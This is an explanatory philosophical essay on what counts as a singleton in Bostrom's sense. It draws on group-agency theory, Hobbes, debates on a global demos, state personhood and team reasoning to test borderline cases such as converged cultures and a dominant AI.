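# What counts as a single decision agency for the world: the criterion for a singleton and its borderline cases

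## Bostrom's definition and what it leaves undecided

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and first used it this way in informal remarks in 2002. Bostrom (2005) wrote those remarks up as a short note, *What is a Singleton?*, which is the standard statement of the idea. The journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed the note in 2006.

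A world government is the most obvious singleton, but Bostrom's concept also includes a machine that runs the planet, and even a world with no government whose cultures have come to hold the same values. He defined it broadly so that one word would cover every arrangement that lets an intelligent species solve problems that need the whole world to act together. He thinks that in the long run, the history of species that gain this ability may look very different from that of species that never do.

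The breadth also makes it hard to know what Bostrom is predicting. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is a historical trend towards larger institutions, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now alliances and international organisations. If only a body that can impose its decisions on everyone counts as a singleton, Bostrom is predicting something like a world state, and the trend is at least relevant. But if agreement on values is enough, the hypothesis could come true without any new institution, and the trend has much less bearing on it.

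### The parts of the definition

The highest level of decision-making is the one that no other decision-maker in the same domain can overrule. A final court of appeal, for example, decides far fewer disputes than the lower courts do, but no other court can overturn its decisions. "Single" therefore applies only to the top level, and there can be any number of decision-makers below it. Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democratic state, full of independent people with unrelated goals.

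A domain is the territory, population and resources over which an agency has, or claims, supremacy. A head teacher's domain is the school, so the head can set the timetable but has no authority over the shop across the road. A singleton's domain is the world, which does not necessarily mean the planet. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. But many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

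The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, one with two or more independent agencies at the highest level. A block of flats is similar if each owner makes the final decisions about one flat and nobody makes them for the whole building. The owners may get on well and even agree about the roof, but they remain independent decision-makers. The present world is multipolar in this sense. Bostrom (2014) states in *Superintelligence* that humanity is not currently a singleton.

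The definition depends most on the phrase "decision-making agency", which Bostrom explains least. In ordinary English an agency is an office with staff, such as a tax agency. In philosophy the word usually means the capacity to act on purposes. Bostrom's note contains no rule for deciding when something is an agency in either sense, or when two apparent agencies are really one.

Bostrom's note describes two powers that such an agency would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency could have one of these powers without the other. An unbeatable army could be secure even if its commanders never governed, and a civil service could govern capably even if any general could depose it.

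It is not clear whether the two powers are part of the definition or merely follow from it. Bostrom introduces them with the words "among its powers would be", which reads more like a description than a condition. The difference matters for cases unlike a state, such as a set of like-minded cultures, because it is difficult to say what it would mean for them to levy a tax. If the powers are conditions, such cultures probably do not qualify as a singleton. If the powers are only typical of singletons, the answer depends on what "single" and "agency" mean, which the definition leaves unexplained.

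Bostrom clearly distinguishes having a power from using it. A superintelligent machine could keep to a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, and the people living under it might hardly notice it. A note in *Superintelligence* goes further and allows for a singleton that nobody detects, so a world that appears to have no central direction could still be a singleton. The note also allows for one that only makes sure states respect certain treaty rules.

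### Five examples with little in common

Bostrom illustrates the definition with five main examples.

- A democratic world republic, in which the inhabitants or their elected representatives choose the goals.
- A world dictatorship.
- A friendly superintelligent machine, provided that it is so powerful that nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. (A close relative is a human mind that someone has copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.)
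- Converged cultures: all sufficiently advanced individuals or societies come, by separate routes, to accept fundamentally the same values or goals.
- A self-enforcing moral code that spreads to everyone.

The moral code is the only example for which Bostrom describes a mechanism. Suppose the code tells followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. While followers are few, an outsider loses little by not joining. Once there are enough of them, and they can tell who complies and can act on it, an outsider does better by joining. Even people who never found the code attractive then adopt it out of self-interest, and it becomes universal without anyone ordering it.

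It is hard to find a feature that all five examples share. The republic and the dictatorship have a central body that makes decisions, and the machine is itself one, but the converged cultures and the moral code do not need one. Agreement on aims defines the converged cultures, but citizens of a republic constantly disagree about aims, and a dictator's subjects may detest the dictator's aims. The republic, the dictator and the machine can use compulsion, as can the followers of the code in a dispersed form, but Bostrom's description of the converged cultures includes no compulsion.

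Bostrom has two ways of fitting every example on his list under one definition. One is to use the word "agency" loosely, so that the common values, together with all the individuals and cultures that embrace them, would be an agency "in the broad sense intended here". This stipulates that the converged cultures count, but gives no reason why they should and no way to decide other doubtful cases.

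Bostrom counts a universally accepted moral code as a singleton only if it is also prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society". A code that forbade only cruelty would presumably fail this condition, since people who obeyed it could still work against each other in other ways. But Bostrom attaches no such condition to cultures that have converged on shared values. Either he assumes that shared values bring coordinated behaviour with them, which would need an argument, or he holds the cultures to a weaker standard than the code.

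The other feature that unites the list is what Bostrom calls the "one essential property" of all singletons, the ability to solve global coordination problems. In a coordination problem, separate choices leave everyone worse off than a joint choice would. Fishing boats on a shared lake are a common example. Each crew gains by taking a few more fish, whatever the other crews do, but if they all do so the stock collapses. A limit that bound every boat would have left every crew better off. Bostrom's global examples include arms races and a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources the colonists want.

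### How the wording changed

*Superintelligence* repeats the definition with small changes, and at different points in the book Bostrom identifies singletons by different marks.

The first statement is nearly the same as the old one, except that the single agency now takes its decisions "at the global level" rather than the "highest" level. The two are not equivalent, because the United Nations operates at the global level but its member states can defy it.

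A few pages later Bostrom gives a new list of possible singletons: a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, a strong set of global norms, and an alien overlord. The moral code reappears as the set of norms, which are now explicitly required to include effective provisions for their own enforcement. The converged cultures are missing, but the list is only illustrative and Bostrom does not say that they no longer qualify, so their absence may not mean that he changed his view. Still, everything on the new list could make an unwilling party comply, which was not true of the 2005 list.

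The same passage gives more weight to the ability to solve coordination problems. This ability was an essential property in 2005, but in 2014 it is the "defining characteristic", so a singleton is any "form of agency" that can solve every major coordination problem the world faces. The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" help describe the change. A condition is necessary for something if nothing qualifies without it. Being a citizen is necessary for voting in many national elections, but it is not enough, because children are citizens too. A condition is sufficient if whatever meets it qualifies. Being born in Paris is sufficient for being born in France, but it is not necessary, because people born in Lyon were also born in France.

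The 2005 wording gives a property that all singletons share, which is a necessary condition. It leaves open whether a multipolar world might have the property too, say through patient diplomacy among independent states. The 2014 wording makes the property a defining characteristic, which ought to be both necessary and sufficient, so any world in which some agency can solve all the major problems is a singleton. But this wording doesn't specify what counts as an agency. Someone who thinks that the diplomats of independent states do not form one can accept the 2014 wording and still call a world run by such diplomacy multipolar.

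In a later chapter of *Superintelligence*, on what a patient and far-sighted civilisation could achieve, Bostrom defines a singleton as "a sufficiently internally coordinated political structure with no external opponents". This version has two conditions, one internal and one external, and "sufficiently" makes the internal one a matter of degree. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter by the book's weekly online reading group, shortens the phrase to "being internally coordinated and having no opponents". Taken literally, the version without "external" would disqualify a world republic with an opposition party.

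Bostrom argues that a body enforcing an agreement between rival states on their vital security interests "would in effect need to constitute a singleton", since it would have to prevail even against several signatories at once. Here he identifies a singleton by its power to enforce a decision. Two pages later, however, he suggests that a singleton might arise almost at once from a treaty that resolves all important global coordination problems, and there he emphasizes what the treaty achieves.

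Other writers have varied the definition further. An online argument map of the book, also called *Superintelligence*, uses the phrase "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. Adding "effective" is useful because it allows other bodies to hold important titles, as long as they have no real influence.

The creator of the entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, signs as Pablo. He or she begins with Bostrom's definition and then writes that for humanity to constitute a singleton it must "behave roughly like a coherent agent", citing *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The cited page of *Superintelligence* gives the defining characteristic but does not contain the phrase about a coherent agent. The phrase is not a paraphrase of that characteristic either, because a group can be good at solving its coordination problems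 and still be incoherent in other ways, for instance by reversing its policies every few years. Pablo's wording also omits the two powers and requires humanity to be unified, whereas Bostrom allowed for a machine or an alien.

*Singleton*, a LessWrong entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, instead includes both powers in the definition, so an agency that lacks effective control or cannot prevent threats is not a singleton. (Whether it must be able to prevent them for ever is a separate question. Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable".) The entry adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may obliterate the one it takes over. This is incompatible with Pablo's sentence as a general criterion, because a humanity that no longer exists does not behave like a coherent agent. The entry also fits poorly with Bostrom's defining characteristic,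 because it says that a "suitable" singleton could solve world coordination problems, which implies that an unsuitable one could not or would not.

### Four candidate tests

Behind these wordings are four different ideas about what makes a world's decision-making single.

- The shared-goals test: the world is one agency if its powerful actors pursue the same final aims, meaning the things they want for their own sake and not as a means to something else. This is the idea behind the converged cultures, and part of the idea behind a coherent agent.
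- The enforcement test: the world is one agency if some body or mechanism can make its decisions hold against anyone. The treaty enforcer passes by design, and so do global norms that come with their own enforcement.
- The no-rivals test: the world is one agency if no other actor can threaten or block the leading one. Bostrom's proviso about the superintelligent machine amounts to this, as does the phrase "no external opponents". An effective rival, for this purpose, is an actor able to defeat, deter or block the leading agency on a matter of importance.
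- The coordination test: the world is one agency if it can solve its major global coordination problems. This is the defining characteristic of 2014 without the word "agency", which a test for agency cannot take for granted.

The tests overlap, and a world dictator with total control would probably pass at least the last three. They are worth separating because each could be necessary, sufficient, both or neither. A clear singleton that fails a test shows that the test is not necessary, and a world that passes it but is clearly not a singleton shows that it is not sufficient.

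Both moves depend on having some cases that are clear in advance. Bostrom explicitly excludes the present, multipolar world, so a test that counted it as a singleton would be too weak. The republic, the dictatorship and the dominant machine are about as clear as hypothetical examples of a singleton can be. The converged cultures are a less clear example. If they fail a test that the other examples pass, the test may be wrong, or Bostrom may have been wrong to list them.

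## When a collection of decision-makers is one agent

Whether a world republic or a set of like-minded cultures has a single decision-making agency depends on when many decision-makers count as one. Philosophers have mostly studied this question in smaller groups, such as courts, companies and states. In *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a deliberately minimal definition of an agent. An agent has beliefs about how things are and preferences about how they should be on the issues it faces, and it acts to satisfy those preferences as far as possible, given its beliefs.

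*Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2009) adopts this definition to study world politics. Under it, people, cats and dogs are agents, while rocks and armchairs are not. Even a thermostat qualifies at a stretch, since it registers the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. An agent in this sense need not be conscious or have an office with staff, so the definition fits Bostrom's broad concept.

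A group agent is a collection of individuals organised so that it forms beliefs and preferences as a whole and acts on them. List and Koenig-Archibugi use the term "organizational structure" for the rules, procedures and conventions by which the members coordinate their decisions and actions. A company's structure includes its board and reporting lines, and a state's includes its formal and informal institutions. The strangers in a subway carriage have no such structure and so are not a group agent, although they could become one if the train broke down and they worked out a way to decide what to do. The members of a group agent don't have to agree, but their disagreements can leave the group with beliefs and preferences that nobody could act on.

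### Three blocs and a ban

Imagine a world assembly in which three blocs of equal size consider a new technology. They vote on two premises and a conclusion.

| | This technology is catastrophic | If it is, it must be banned | Ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's position is consistent. Bloc A accepts both premises and supports a ban. Bloc B thinks the technology is catastrophic but denies that this calls for a ban, perhaps because it expects a ban to drive the work underground. Bloc C would ban a catastrophic technology but thinks this one is safe enough. But the assembly has voted, two blocs to one each time, to accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, so no course of action could satisfy all three of its positions.

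This is the discursive dilemma. An older version, the doctrinal paradox, comes from the study of courts. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* includes an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges must order a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds fault only with the evidence, another only with the confession, and the third with neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, even though a majority rejects each ground for it. Pettit points out that the problem can arise whenever there are three or more decision-makers and two or more premises.

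List and Pettit proved that no procedure for settling linked questions like these can guarantee a full and consistent set of answers if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member equal weight, and settles every proposition by the same rule, based only on what the members think about that proposition. To be an agent, an assembly has to relax at least one of these requirements.

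### The price of consistency

The assembly could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. It would then ban the technology and could state its reasons. But two of the three blocs oppose the ban, and either could prevent it by voting insincerely. If Bloc B pretended to think the technology safe, the assembly would reject the first premise and would not impose the ban. Its official belief would then be that the technology is safe, which most of its members think false. Bloc C could also prevent the ban by rejecting the second premise.

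Voting only on the conclusion removes this temptation and respects the majority against the ban. But B and C opposed the ban for different reasons, so the assembly has no view about why it decided as it did. If it later had to decide whether to build shelters against the same technology, its earlier decision would not guide it. A body that always voted this way could end up with decisions that make little sense together.

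The assembly could also vote on the questions in sequence and treat each result as binding on the later ones. This guarantees consistency, but in the example the last question always gets the answer that a majority rejects, so whoever sets the agenda can choose which majority to overrule. If the ban comes last, the assembly has to impose it. If the second premise comes last, the assembly has already declared the technology catastrophic and refused to ban it, so it has to deny that a catastrophic technology should be banned. If the first premise comes last, the assembly has to find that the technology is not catastrophic.

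Another remedy is to raise the threshold. If the assembly accepts a statement only when more than two-thirds of the members do, it can never accept both premises and the denial of the conclusion. Fewer than a third of the members would dissent from each of these three statements, so at least one member would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But in the example every majority is exactly two-thirds, so the assembly would reach no view on anything, and the technology would go ahead by default.

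The members could let one bloc make the final decision, which secures consistency by taking away everyone else's say. Or they could take provisional votes, notice when the results conflict, and discuss which one to reverse. This is closest to how a thoughtful person handles conflicting beliefs, but it is slow and works only if some members are willing to accept a position they think is wrong.

The same three blocs with the same opinions would ban the technology under one procedure and permit it under another. So the assembly's decision depends on its members' opinions about the ban, their opinions about the linked questions, and the rule for combining those opinions. This is List and Pettit's main reason for treating a group agent as an agent in its own right, though they don't think it has any mysterious existence apart from its members.

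Strategic voting weakens their case somewhat. If the blocs vote on the premises only to get the conclusion they want, the assembly's decision will tend to match the majority's opinion of the ban after all. Even then, the blocs need a common procedure before they have anything to manipulate.

### Hobbes on what makes a multitude one

Thomas Hobbes gave a simpler answer in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). For Hobbes, a person is someone who speaks or acts, either for themselves or for others. A multitude becomes one person when each member authorises the same representative, and so takes responsibility for whatever the representative does in their name. The person is one because of "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". Bostrom's converged cultures have only the unity of the represented, since they resemble each other but nobody represents them.

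For Hobbes, the representative may be one man or an assembly that decides by majority. An assembly with an even number of members may tie. If any member can veto the rest, the assembly will often be "mute" on the most serious matters, and Hobbes thought such an assembly unfit to govern.

However, Hobbes did not foresee the discursive dilemma. The three blocs have a single assembly, nobody has a veto, and there is a clear majority on every question, but their combined verdicts are still inconsistent. A single representative is therefore not enough if it is itself a group, because it also needs a way to keep its decisions consistent. A monarch can use his own mind to do this, and later in *Leviathan* Hobbes argues in favour of monarchy that a monarch cannot disagree with himself out of envy or interest, as an assembly can.

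Hobbes's requirement is stronger than Bostrom's because he was explaining how the governed become one person. A superintelligent machine that nobody had authorised would not represent humanity, so humanity would not be one person under its rule. The machine would still be a single agency at the highest level.

### Could humanity be a group agent?

A good procedure may still fail if the members will not accept its results. In debates about world government, the usual version of this objection is that there is no global "demos", a people capable of governing itself democratically. List and Koenig-Archibugi think much of this debate confuses the question of who the members of a demos are with the question of what they can do together.

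The membership question has two main answers. One is that the members are all the people a decision affects, which for climate change would include everyone. The other is that they are people with a shared identity, which at present usually means a nation. Neither answer guarantees that these people can make decisions together. List and Koenig-Archibugi give the example of Iraq after the American invasion of 2003, when social discord at first prevented the population from functioning as a demos, however desirable that might have been.

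They therefore add a capacity condition. A collection of people is a demos only if it could function as a state-like group agent, given suitable democratic institutions. It need not have those institutions yet, but there must be a feasible route to them from present circumstances. By this test, the population of Europe is closer to being a demos than it was a hundred years ago, while Yugoslavia's population failed the test as the country broke up.

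A singleton has to be an actual agency, whereas a demos needs only the capacity to become one. List and Koenig-Archibugi describe a demos as at most an ingredient of a state. But a singleton does not have to be democratic, so a world population could fail their condition for a demos and still live under a singleton.

They propose to measure the capacity in two parts. The first, external coherence, is whether the group has consistent preferences at all. Suppose the options on climate change are that all countries cut emissions, only rich countries do, or none do. A third of the world prefers them in that order. Another third puts cuts by rich countries first, then no cuts, then cuts by all. The last third puts no cuts first, then cuts by all, then cuts by rich countries. Different majorities then prefer cuts by all to cuts by rich countries, cuts by rich countries to no cuts, and no cuts to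 cuts by all. These preferences form a cycle, so the world as a whole has no consistent ranking of the options. They propose to measure external coherence by how rarely such cycles occur.

If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of people and options grew, so a group of several billion would be especially prone to them. But real opinions are not spread so evenly, and even slight departures from an even spread can make cycles much less likely. Researchers have found surprisingly few cycles in practice, although List and Koenig-Archibugi knew of no study that had looked for them across national borders.

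The second part, internal cohesion, is the members' ability to work together on the group's decisions. If the second group in the climate example grew to more than half of the world, the cycle would disappear because that group's ranking would be the majority's, but the world would be just as divided. As a remedy, List and Koenig-Archibugi look for agreement on what the dispute is about. They do not think everyone has to want the same thing, except perhaps on fundamental matters such as basic rights.

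They measure this using an idea from the economist Duncan Black. Preferences are "single-peaked" if the options can be arranged on a line so that everyone has a favourite point and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Opinions about a speed limit are usually like this, since someone whose favourite is 50 will prefer 60 to 70. Black proved that single-peaked preferences never produce cycles, and that the middle person's favourite option beats or ties with every other. The measure of cohesion is the largest share of the group whose preferences fit on one such line.

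This measure is very rough. In the climate example with three equal groups, any two groups fit on a line but all three do not, so the score is two-thirds. That is the lowest score possible with three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the people, and everyone else fits on a line with that option in the middle. If the second group grew to 60 per cent and the others shrank to 20 per cent each, the score would rise to 80 per cent, even though the three groups would still disagree about exactly the same things. List and Koenig-Archibugi offer the measure as a first attempt and compare it to a simple diagnostic test for a complicated illness.

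List and Koenig-Archibugi work through only one case, the creation of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and other atrocities. In the 1990s negotiations, one camp of governments wanted a strong, independent court. Another feared that the great powers would use a court against weaker states, and wanted a weak one or none. A third wanted the court to be subordinate to the UN Security Council. List and Koenig-Archibugi inferred each camp's full ranking from its delegates' arguments, and found that pairwise votes might have produced a cycle. But in July 1998, 120 governments voted for the statute of a strong court, with 7 against and 21 abstentions.

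They attribute the change largely to years of discussion among officials, legal experts and campaign groups, which persuaded many uncommitted states to adopt the first camp's position. The chair of the final conference also put together a package with some concessions. The case is good evidence that negotiators can overcome this kind of division, but weaker evidence about humanity, because governments stand in for their populations, as List and Koenig-Archibugi acknowledge. The vote also did not make the world's states one agent on this issue, since a government that disliked the result could stay out of the court.

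They also think that state-like agency comes in degrees, with a well-ordered state at one end of the scale and a Hobbesian state of nature, which has no common authority, at the other. The institutions of the European Union are presumably somewhere in the middle. Degrees of agency are a difficulty for Bostrom's definition because "single" implies a definite number. If several states gradually merged into one, it would be unclear for a time whether to count one agency or several, and knowing more about their institutions would not necessarily settle it.

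### Is the lack of a demos decisive?

In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* (2014), the political theorist Laura Valentini distinguishes four things sceptics might mean by the slogan in her title. They might mean that global democracy is undesirable, that it is infeasible now, that it will always be infeasible, or that achieving it would do too much moral harm. She accepts only that it is infeasible now.

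She replies to the first that some decisions already apply to everyone. Border controls restrict where everyone can go, and climate policy affects everyone's interests. She replies to the third that large democracies already work without strong solidarity between all their citizens, and that Canada and India have combined democracy with deep diversity. Voters might struggle to follow world politics, but parties and professional politicians could follow much of it for them, as they do in national politics.

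None of this proves that a global demos is possible, and Valentini doesn't think she has to prove it. An ideal can be worth pursuing as long as nobody has shown that it is unattainable. Abolition was worth pursuing even though nobody could have shown in advance how a society that depended on slavery would manage without it.

The fourth objection is that people unite only in opposition to a despot, so a global demos would need a global despot first. Valentini answers that people might unite for other reasons, such as a common fear of nuclear war.

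She accepts that global democracy is infeasible today, and her reason bears on whether a world body would be an agent. She imagines a democratic world body for climate policy that votes to make polluters pay, which obliges the United States to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She finds such a vote almost unthinkable today, and expects that the United States would refuse to comply anyway. A body in that position would have attitudes but could not act on them, so it would not be an agent even on the thin definition.

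The argument counts only against a democratic singleton in the near future. Valentini's conditions for a demos are mutual trust and some shared principles. A world dictator could rule without much of either, and a sufficiently powerful machine might not need anyone's cooperation.

### The dispute over whether states are persons

Someone could accept all this and still think that talk of group agents is only figurative. Scholars of international relations constantly write that states want, fear or believe things, but Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, reports that most of them, if asked whether they mean this literally, say that states only behave "as if" they were persons. If they are right, a world state would also be only an "as if" agency, and the number of agencies in the world might depend on how observers found it convenient to talk.

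Alexander Wendt, who has also argued that a world state is inevitable, maintains that states really are persons in at least one sense. He asks whether states have intentions, whether they are organisms, and whether they are conscious. He thinks that they have intentions but that, on the usual assumption that everything is ultimately physical, they are at most superorganisms, like beehives, and are not conscious. His firm conclusion is therefore close to List and Pettit's thin notion of agency.

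One of his arguments is that theories treating states as persons work so well that it would be a miracle if state persons were not real. This is not very convincing, because treating a thermostat as if it wanted a warm room also works well, and few people would conclude that it really has desires. In any case, successful prediction does not show where one agent ends and the next begins. An observer might predict an alliance's behavior for years by treating it as a single unit, before it fell apart.

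Wendt's case against reducing a state's intentions to those of its citizens is stronger. On the reductive view, a group intends something when its members intend it and know this about each other. But people often go along with a policy they do not intend, because they fear punishment, feel solidarity or accept the rules by which others chose it. A state's intention can also outlast everyone who first held it. Wendt also argues that no individual can intend to fight a war, because no individual controls one. The three blocs are another example, since under premise voting the assembly would intend a ban that most of its members oppose.

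Wendt also notes that people can have a collective intention without forming a collective agent. His most striking example is war, which requires both sides to keep fighting and ends if one surrenders, though no one would call the two armies a single agent. So mutual dependence, however elaborate, is not enough to make a group one agent either.

Wendt divides groups that act as agents into "plural subjects" and corporate agents. The members of a plural subject, such as a poetry reading group, pursue a common goal but make their choices in a decentralised way. A corporate agent, such as a state or company, has a central authority that can impose binding decisions on its members. Wendt describes the European Union as a mixed case that is less capable of agency because it has institutions but no such authority. Bostrom's phrase "decision-making agency" most naturally suggests a corporate agent,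 but the people who share his moral code would have to be a plural subject, if they are an agent at all.

In *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), Peter Lomas objected that Wendt's thin notion of a person leaves out moral criteria and is false to the full nature of human beings. He also doubted that any real state is ever the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and said such a state would be suspect if it existed. Wendt replied curtly in *How not to argue against state personhood* (2005). He allowed that states may not be persons after all, but said that Lomas never engages with his central points and seems not to have read the relevant literature. He insisted that the question matters because scholars need an answer to explain patterns in world politics, such as how states balance against each other's power.

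Wendt's argument is stronger on the moral question, at least for the purpose of counting agencies. He distinguished psychological persons from moral and legal ones and limited his claim to the first. A singleton can also be thoroughly bad, so an agent need not deserve moral respect. Lomas's practical doubt is more important. Real states contain ministries and factions with conflicting aims, and a world state would probably contain more of them. But this would stop them from being agents only if an agent had to be perfectly unified, and on List and Koenig-Archibugi's view agency comes in degrees.

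Oprisko and Kaliher (2014), in *The State as a Person?*, accept that the state is a social person and find the idea helpful, but reject Wendt's attempt to treat it as a biological person too. A singleton needs only social personhood.

### The minimum for a decision-making agency

At the least, a decision-making agency for the world needs attitudes on major global issues that belong to it as a whole, and some means of acting on them. If it has many members, it also needs rules or conventions for settling its view when they disagree, including when majorities support contradictory positions. These may be informal and may leave some questions unanswered for a long time. But a body that routinely failed to reach any position on urgent matters would hardly count as making the world's decisions.

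A dictator and a dominant machine meet this minimum. A world republic does too, provided its constitution gives it a way to resolve the discursive dilemma.

It is harder to say whether the moral code makes its followers a single agent. Conventions can be an organisational structure, so the absence of a government does not rule it out, and Bostrom's requirement of coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour covers the part of agency that involves action. But followers will interpret the code differently in some new situations. If the code includes a way to settle these disputes, its followers could be a group agent. Otherwise, they may act alike in familiar cases but divide in new ones, without a common view.

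The converged cultures, as Bostrom describes them, do not meet the minimum, because cultures with the same values can remain separate decision-makers. Blocs A and C might have identical values, and both would ban a technology they considered catastrophic, but they disagree about whether this one is. They therefore have no shared position on the ban, even if we call them an "agency" in a broad sense.

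Perhaps he assumed that such advanced cultures would soon agree on a way to settle these questions. In that case they could become one agent, but only because of the agreed procedure. An observer might also find that the cultures already behaved roughly like a coherent agent, as Pablo's wording requires. List and Koenig-Archibugi respond to a similar idea in democratic theory, that a people is a demos if an impartial observer could attribute a general will to it. They reply that a group can appear to outsiders to have one will and still lack the cohesion to carry out any decision. The cultures could do without a procedure only if they agreed on both the facts and the values in every question that required them to act together.

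## Shared goals as the mark of unity

The converged cultures make the shared-goals test appealing. Bostrom counts them as a singleton even though they may have no agreed way to settle disputes about facts. Someone might think this hardly matters, because people who want all the same things are already on the same side and can work out the details later.

Bostrom does not spell out an argument for counting them. The natural one goes like this:

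1. The world's powerful actors all have the same final aims.
2. Actors with the same final aims have nothing to fight over.
3. Actors with nothing to fight over will act as a single agent with those aims would.
4. Actors who act as a single agent would are a single agency.

The last premise is doubtful because a group can appear to have one will without being an agent. The earlier premises are also doubtful, since actors with the same aims can still fight, and even those at peace may fail to act together.

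### Two senses of "the same goal"

Imagine two perfect copies of one person on a sinking ship, with one place left in the lifeboat. Each thinks "I want to survive", so in one sense they have the same goal. But "I" refers to a different person each time, and only one can get what he wants, so each may be willing to push the other overboard.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the usual names for this distinction come from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Under Philip Pettit's test, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can fully state it without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, like the "his" in "it is in his interest". Egoism, the view that each person should promote his or her own welfare, is agent-relative.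 If everyone accepted it, they would agree completely about ethics but each pursue a different end.

The same could happen to Bostrom's cultures. Suppose every advanced culture came to believe that a culture ought to preserve its own traditions and settle as many planets as it can. They would have converged on a value but would be rivals for every habitable planet. They might live in peace while there were planets to spare, but the shared value would not be the reason. The shared-goals test is therefore plausible only for agent-neutral goals, such as that there be as little suffering as possible, no matter who suffers or who prevents it.

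In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) shows how much can depend on shared goals. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. The attackers are emulations, which are software copies of human brains that behave as the originals would. If each emulation cares about its own survival, a first strike is a disaster for them. If they care only about a shared aim, they can replace the dead with new copies and carry on. Shulman calls a group with such a shared aim a superorganism. The members of either group could be exact copies of one another, so similarity does not explain the difference.

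Shulman also describes how a self-referring goal might lead to a common one. Someone who cares only about her own future copies, and cares about them equally, will usually get more of what she wants if the copies care equally about one another. She therefore has a self-interested reason to make them care about one another in this way.

### Common goals without joint action

Now suppose that the actors do share the same goals. Five settlements want to build a telescope, and none of them minds who gets the credit. Each must ship one part to either of two equally good sites, and the telescope works only if all five parts arrive at the same site. The settlements cannot exchange messages in time, so each picks a site at random. Each of the other four has a one-in-two chance of matching the first settlement's choice, so the chance that all four match it is 1 in 16. With ten settlements, the chance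 that all the parts arrive at the same site would be 1 in 512. A single decision-maker who controlled all the parts would send them to the same site every time.

Everyone in this example has the same goals. They fail because nothing connects their five choices. Exact copies with exactly the same information might do better, since the reasoning that led one to the first site would lead the others there too. But their likeness would be a handicap if the task required them to go to different sites.

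The example depends on the two sites being equally good. When one option is plainly better, the difficulty mostly disappears in practice, but it is hard to explain why. In Michael Bacharach's version of the problem, reproduced in the online lecture *What Is Team Reasoning?*, two people must each click on A or B. If both click on A they get £100 each, if both click on B they get £1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo.

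Everyone can see that both should choose A, but standard game theory assumes only that each player maximizes her expected payoff, given what she believes the other will do. A is better if she thinks the other has more than a 1 in 101 chance of choosing A. If she were certain that the other would choose B, she should choose B too. Knowing that the other player is rational does not help, because she learns only that the other is in the same position. She could assume that the other is equally likely to choose either, which would make A clearly best, but then she is treating the other player's choice as random rather than rational.

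In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) report that the overwhelming majority of people in experiments choose the better option in Hi-Lo, so the game is not a practical problem. They are interested in what these people are doing that the standard theory leaves out. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that what the theory omits also matters in harder cases. In that game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

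| | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | 8 each | 0 for the cooperator, 10 for the defector | 6 each |
| Average payoff | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose that both players care only about their average payoff, not their own. They now share a goal and are no longer tempted to exploit each other, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a form of Hi-Lo. But a player who expects the other to defect should still defect, because the average would then be 6 rather than 5. With these numbers, cooperating is the better choice only for a player who thinks there is more than a 1 in 4 chance that the other will cooperate. Two perfectly unselfish players who distrust each other could therefore end up with an average of 6 instead of 8.

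### The reply from team reasoning

Bacharach and Sugden both thought that the standard theory has people ask the wrong question. Gold notes in a handbook chapter that they developed the idea separately. A player who asks "What should I do?" has to guess what the other will do. If she asks "What should we do?" instead, she can see at once that both should choose A, and then does her part. In Bacharach's words, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, she "works out the best possible feasible combination of actions for all the members".

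Gold and Sugden set this out as a pattern of inference. I belong to a group. Everyone in it thinks of the group as a single agent and wants to maximize the group's payoff. One combination of actions achieves this better than any other. So I should do my part in that combination. Every premise except the first must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

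Team reasoning explains well why people succeed at Hi-Lo, but it does not justify the shared-goals test. Players can want the group's payoff to be high without thinking of the group as a unit, as the two players who care about the average payoff do. If they saw themselves as a unit, they would both cooperate. Team reasoning works because the players already regard themselves as one agent, which is what shared goals were meant to establish.

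Bacharach thought that whether people see themselves as "we" depends largely on how the situation strikes them. He compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that looks like a duck to some people and a rabbit to others. Someone who sees the dilemma as "our" problem also has to consider that the other player may not. If players who don't see it that way defect, then with the payoffs in the table, cooperating is best for the pair only if each player is more likely than not to see it as "our" problem.

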